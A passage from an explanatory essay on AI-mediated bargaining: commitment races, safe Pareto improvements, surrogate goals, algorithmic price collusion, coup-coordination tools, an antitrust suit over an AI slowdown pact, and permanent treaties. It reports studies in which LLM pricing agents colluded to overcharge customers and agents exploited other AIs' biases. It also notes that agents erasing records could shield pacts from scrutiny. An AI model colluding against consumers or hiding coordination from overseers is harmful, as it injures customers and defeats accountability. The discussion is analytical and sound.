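B could try to avoid a collision by reading A's program before choosing its own. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why this might leave B much worse off. A can add a clause that demands more from any rival that looked first, since such a rival is probably planning to adapt. If the clause demands 70, looking guarantees B only 30. B does better to demand 70 without looking if it thinks A is less than 44 per cent likely to insist on 70 anyway. This is the same threshold as in the race, because looking before choosing in effect means committing second.

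B could instead use a program that lowers its demand whenever the two sides would clash. But A can exploit that too, by demanding 70 from any program it expects to back down.

The agents might still avoid a clash if they think alike, since each could expect the other to reach the same conclusion and both could then choose the even split. DiGiovanni doubts that all advanced AI systems will be similar enough for this to work. Two agents could share a theory of rational choice and still notice different evidence or model the situation differently.

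*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. The author later found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The revised claim is that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

The optimistic reply is strongest when rivals write their programs together, before either has made a commitment, because they can agree on a split and build it into both programs. If A has already bound itself to demanding 70, B can only give in or fight, even with a conditional program. Conflict also follows if A's program is set to accept no less than 62.5 and B's is set to concede no more than 50, even though both commitments are conditional and each side thinks its own is fair.

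### Making conflict milder without encouraging it

Rivals who can't rule out a clash could try to make it less destructive, but this can leave both worse off. Suppose A and B agree to settle clashes in court, which leaves each with 10 instead of a loss of 20. If their delegates take this into account, the delegates will make high demands more often. In the symmetric equilibrium, each now demands 70 half the time, and each side's average payoff falls from 44.3 to 40.

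If the delegates keep choosing as they did before, however, both sides gain.

| | Chance each demands 70 | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash costs each side 20 | 29% | 8% | 44.3 |
| A clash gives each 10, and delegates adjust | 50% | 25% | 40.0 |
| A clash gives each 10, and delegates choose as before | 29% | 8% | 46.7 |

The last row is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how delegates bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. Here the outcome changes only if the delegates would have clashed, and in that case both sides do better.

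*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to keep the delegates' choices the same. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can send an army to claim the desert or keep the army at home for defence. If both claim the desert, the resulting war reduces each country's payoff by 3.

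The two parliaments could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies and to press any claim by sending only the country's leader. They would also penalise the commissions as heavily for a clash between the leaders as for a war. The commissions then face the same incentives as before, so they should claim the desert just as often. But if both leaders claim it, each country gets 1 instead of losing 3.

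Each parliament's instruction has to depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone could be invaded. The parliaments only have to assume that the commissions will ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and will play two games with the same structure in the same way. They don't have to agree on what would be fair or predict how the commissions will bargain.

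*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea to improve other outcomes as well as conflict. In its version of Chicken, a crash costs each player 9. If one player swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede, because swerving is always better for that player, but conceding produces the largest total payoff.

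The players can commit to using that larger total. They first write "dare" or "swerve" on paper in a symbolic round, then carry out what they agreed to do for that result. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 in return, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they draw lots between crashing and both swerving, which reduces the average loss from 9 to 2. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have no reason to choose differently than in the original game.

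Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments like this made safe Pareto improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also make contracts with an outside party, such improvements exist in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

### When would rivals agree to this?

Owners who know that a clash will be mild may choose more aggressive delegates. In the demand game, replacing the conflict outcome with a payoff of 10 still helps both sides as long as each delegate demands 70 less than about 38 per cent of the time. Above that rate, both sides would have been better off with the more destructive conflict. Each side therefore needs evidence that the other chose its demands as if the original conflict were still possible.

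*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether each side would choose such a scheme on its own. The paper proposes programs that can *renegotiate*. Each program first computes what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the plans would clash and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep to the original plans.

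For example, two AI assistants might have to choose a meeting time for their owners. One owner prefers slot 1 and the other prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, the meeting never happens. With renegotiation, the assistants can switch to slot 3, so neither owner has to accept the other's first choice.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player loses nothing by adding renegotiation to its program if it is certain that the other side won't punish it. This means the other program must respond to the renegotiating program as it would to the original, unless both programs agree on an improvement. This assumption seems reasonable when the programs are easy to read, but a suspicious government might take any willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness.

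The players could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program's set. They show that, under further assumptions about the players' beliefs, both sides will accept enough outcomes to guarantee each the worst payoff it could get from any efficient deal. If the most lopsided split available is 70–30 in either side's favor, each side gets at least 30.

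In the demand game, a clash would then leave each side with 30 instead of a loss of 20. If the delegates' demands stayed the same, the average payoff would rise to about 48.4. But a delegate also gets 30 by giving way, so one that expected renegotiation would have nothing to lose by demanding 70. If both always did so, each would get 30, well below the original average of 44.3. The guarantee protects the players from the loss of 20, but doesn't ensure that they do better than they would have without renegotiation.

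### Giving threats a harmless target

Automatic devices can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would harm whoever made it, so a greater power to commit can also make extortion more profitable. *Surrogate goals* are a proposed defence against the worst results. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent that adds a strong new desire that nobody make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses to give in and the threat is carried out, the sphere is made but nobody is killed.

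Suppose B demands 100 from A and threatens to do 1,000 worth of damage. A pays 70 per cent of the time, and B carries out the threat whenever A refuses. A's average loss is 370, with 70 from payments and 300 from damage. If B threatens to make the sphere instead, and A pays just as often, A's average loss by its original goals is only 70. The surrogate goal removes most of the harm but doesn't prevent the extortion.

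B will switch only if the new threat makes it at least as much as the original. Suppose carrying out the original threat costs B 50, so that B makes an average of 55 (70 − 0.3 × 50). If the sphere costs 40 to make, B makes 58 and prefers the new threat. If platinum prices rise and the sphere costs 80, B makes only 46 and goes back to threatening real damage. But a very cheap sphere would attract threats from people who couldn't have afforded the original one. Baumann therefore wants the new goal to be about as attractive a target as the old one, which is difficult when costs change and differ between threateners.

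The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the sphere. Once the agent cares, it has a reason to hide that it does, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. Developers could also build the surrogate goal into an AI system from the start and let others inspect it. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive the other finds each threat. Fearon's problem of private information can therefore return here, even if the talks avoid it elsewhere.

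The surrogate goal must also be separate from what the agent already values. If it were "prevent murder", a death threat would target both the surrogate goal and the agent's original values. The surrogate goal also shouldn't distract the agent from its ordinary work, so Baumann chose an object that hardly anyone would make by accident.

Rivals could lose the chance to use either method by making other commitments first. DiGiovanni (2026) warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems or the people overseeing them might do this by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI system from ever changing its goals. That is a sensible precaution against other dangers, but it would also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when a rival threatened its owners.

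## Who is harmed when deals become easier to make?

Rivals who avoid fighting each other can still make a deal at someone else's expense. When competing firms agree to stop competing, every firm that signs is better off, but the deal can reduce total welfare once their customers are included.

Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units of a product when the price is *P* dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. If competing firms drive the price down to $20, they sell 80 units and make no profit. Most customers would have paid more than $20, and their savings add up to $3,200 (half of 80 × 80). A cartel would charge $60, the most profitable price.

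| | Price | Units sold | Firms' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $20 | 80 | $0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Cartel | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |

The customers lose $2,400. The firms gain $1,600 of this, and no one gets the other $800, because the firms stop making 40 units that people valued at more than they cost to make.

By Coase's reasoning, the customers could offer the firms $2,000 to keep competing, and both sides would be better off than with the cartel. But each of the 10,000 customers would lose only 24 cents to the cartel, so nobody has much reason to organise the offer. AI agents could organise it with little effort, but then any group of firms could threaten to form a cartel just to collect the payment. Competition law avoids this by giving customers a right to competition, so they don't have to pay firms for it.

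Cartels face the same obstacles as treaties. Members cheat by offering secret discounts, and no court will enforce the agreement. Governments want cartels to keep having this commitment problem, but the tools that would help rivals disarm could also solve it. Suppose two firms split the $1,600 equally, and either could take nearly all of it by secretly undercutting the other, for a gain of $800. If a firm caught by an AI auditor loses both that gain and an $800 deposit, the auditor has to catch half of all cheating to deter it. With a deposit of $7,200, catching one case in ten is enough. An auditor that read the firms' sales records inside a secure enclave, reported only a verdict and then erased everything would also leave prosecutors very little evidence.

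### High prices without an agreement

Pricing software may keep prices high without any agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term *autonomous algorithmic collusion* for prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without being designed to collude. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea to about 2015.

The best-known experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020). Its programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions, keeps a running score for each and increasingly repeats the best ones. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the profit of a perfect cartel, two programs reached about 85, three reached 64 and four reached 56. When the researchers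 forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. The programs had evidently learned to punish undercutting. But this took them hundreds of thousands of rounds, and few firms could let a program experiment for that long in a real market.

Language models are much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues had agents based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent could see up to 100 rounds of past prices and sales, along with its own notes. Its instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high those prices were. The agents often wrote in their notes about the danger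 of a price war.

CoopEval found that repeating a game made language models much more cooperative. Two firms setting prices are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high, as a cartel does. An AI developer that trains its agents to cooperate in such games may also be training them to overcharge customers.

Agents can also collude without coordinating prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which profit-seeking language models ran firms that sold several products. Without communicating, the models divided the market so that each specialised in different products. The paper also cites Affonso (2026), in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI agents.

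Evidence from real markets is thinner. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad et al., 2024) examines German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The study had no list of stations that used the software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. That fits collusion better than it fits software simply helping each station price more accurately, though the result depends on having identified the right stations.

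Real competitors also differ from one another more than the agents in most experiments do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the cartel example, suppose undercutting earns a firm $1,600 once, then nothing, because it starts a permanent price war. If the firm values each round's profit at 40 per cent of the previous round's, its $800 a round is worth about $1,333 in total, so it undercuts. It would stay in the cartel for 60 per cent of the joint profits, which it would value at exactly $1,600. The other firm would then have to accept 40 per cent, which it would do only if it valued each round's profit at 60 per cent or more of the previous round's. Two programs that can't communicate would struggle to find that uneven split. Two AI negotiators could find it easily, so better bargaining may remove one of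 the market's natural protections against collusion.

Antitrust law is poorly prepared for pricing software. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Firms whose software independently arrives at high prices have generally not broken it, although their customers lose just as much as they would if the firms had agreed on those prices.

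### Plots, and the habit of keeping one's word

Forethought lists three main dangers of technology that makes coordination easier. AI companies could collude against the rest of society, a small group could plot a coup, and people could become more selfish and criminal as automated arrangements replace the social ones that reward decent behaviour.

Plotters have trouble trusting one another. If a coup needs 20 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of informing the authorities, the chance that at least one will do so is 64 per cent. Nobody wants to be the first to join. A system that kept each person's offer to join secret until enough others had also offered would remove much of that danger. It would combine conditional commitment with conditional disclosure, as would the devices that could let two countries avoid a war.

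The third, more speculative danger is that automated contracts could encourage cheating in the dealings they don't cover. Suppose a trader could gain $20 by cheating a customer, but would lose $30 in future business when word got around. The trader stays honest. If automated contracts then take over half of that future business and protect customers whatever the trader's reputation, cheating costs only $15, so the trader now has a reason to cheat where the contracts don't apply.

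Forethought still thinks society should develop some of these tools, because the public could also use them to organise against cartels and plots, and because AI developers may need them in order to slow down together when racing is dangerous. It supports only "defence-favoured" versions, which are designed to help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm. One example is a system that would let citizens check what their government is doing without exposing sensitive information. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which versions are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else.

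Privacy is the main difficulty. Forethought notes that a service for introducing people with compatible wishes would invite surveillance if its data were open, and would help criminals find one another if its data were completely secret. It suggests filtering who can see what, but is unsure how best to handle the problem. Giving a court a key to a mediation service's records would probably work for companies in one country. Rival governments would be much less likely to accept this, since neither would confide in a system that the other's courts could open. Outsiders would therefore have the most trouble supervising the deals that gain the most from secrecy.

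### Safety agreement or cartel?

AI companies are already in court over whether a plan to coordinate was a conspiracy. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI developers should slow down together. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to the complaint as described in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in California under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

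The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for a steady stream of improvements, so a slower stream at the same monthly price is an overcharge. Levine reports that the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that no effect on products has appeared yet. They are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself for safety. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they reject a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

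The companies' leaders have said that no company can solve the problem alone. The complaint itself cites a July statement, signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Anthropic seems to have kept to this position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators in its offices, but that any further slowdown depends on the rest of the industry. If the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, holding each one accountable individually won't solve it.

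Both descriptions can fit the same agreement. Suppose a joint slowdown costs subscribers 800 in delayed improvements and saves the companies 300 in spending. If it does nothing for safety, the net loss is 500 and the agreement is simply a cartel. But suppose it also makes a disaster less likely, and the disaster would cost the public 100,000. Then the agreement breaks even if it lowers the risk by half a percentage point. Informed people disagree about that risk by far more than half a point, and the companies that would save the 300 also have the best evidence about it.

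The plaintiffs have a better argument about who should decide. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had written that the government should mediate such talks, or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, so the option the plaintiffs prefer may be unavailable for now.

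Stan reports that the complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The case also rests almost entirely on public statements. Companies that made the same pact secretly, through agents that erased their records, would have left the plaintiffs much less evidence. If the suit succeeds on this basis, companies could learn to be less open about the agreements that the public has most reason to examine.

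The court has not ruled on any of these claims. On 3 October, Levine reported that the plaintiffs had served all four companies but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. The court had not certified a class, which it would have to do before the case could cover other subscribers.

### Settlements that never end

A deal could also harm people who aren't born yet. An AI-run institution of the kind *AGI and Lock-In* describes could bind them to it for millions of years, and unlike customers, they can't sue.

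A bargain reflects what each side could get without it. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. Any settlement A would accept today gives B less than 0.2 of the prize. If B would have caught up with A within 20 years, a settlement made once they were equal would have given each side between 0.4 and 0.6. A permanent treaty signed today leaves B's grandchildren with less than 0.2 because of an imbalance that would have lasted only 20 years.

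The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a mild version of this. It recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Its original term was 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Members can still withdraw with three months' notice, but they might not be able to leave a treaty enforced by an AI system with force of its own.

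Expiry dates would give later generations a chance to change the terms and correct the signers' mistakes about what was fair or dangerous. But a promise that ends on a known date can fail long before that date. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated ten times, neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

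Letting a treaty expire can also cause the war it was meant to prevent. In Powell's problem of the rising power, A attacks this year if B's promises will lapse before next year. A binding promise by B to give A 60 per cent of both years' prizes would keep the peace, but it would also fix most of next year's division.

The two sides can commit to much less than that. If A takes all of this year's prize, a guarantee of 0.2 next year is enough to stop it from attacking, and the other 0.8 can stay open to renegotiation. In longer treaties, rivals could likewise make permanent only the terms needed to prevent an attack and let the others lapse after power has shifted. A ban on a catastrophic weapon might need to be permanent, but a division of territory in space probably wouldn't.

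Permanent agreements sometimes protect the weak. If B were the side in decline, a renegotiation in 20 years would take away much of what it has now. Renegotiation also excludes anyone not powerful enough to take part. Two governments dividing the resources of the solar system could set some aside for other countries and later generations, but those people have nothing to offer in return, so easier bargaining alone gives the governments no reason to do it.
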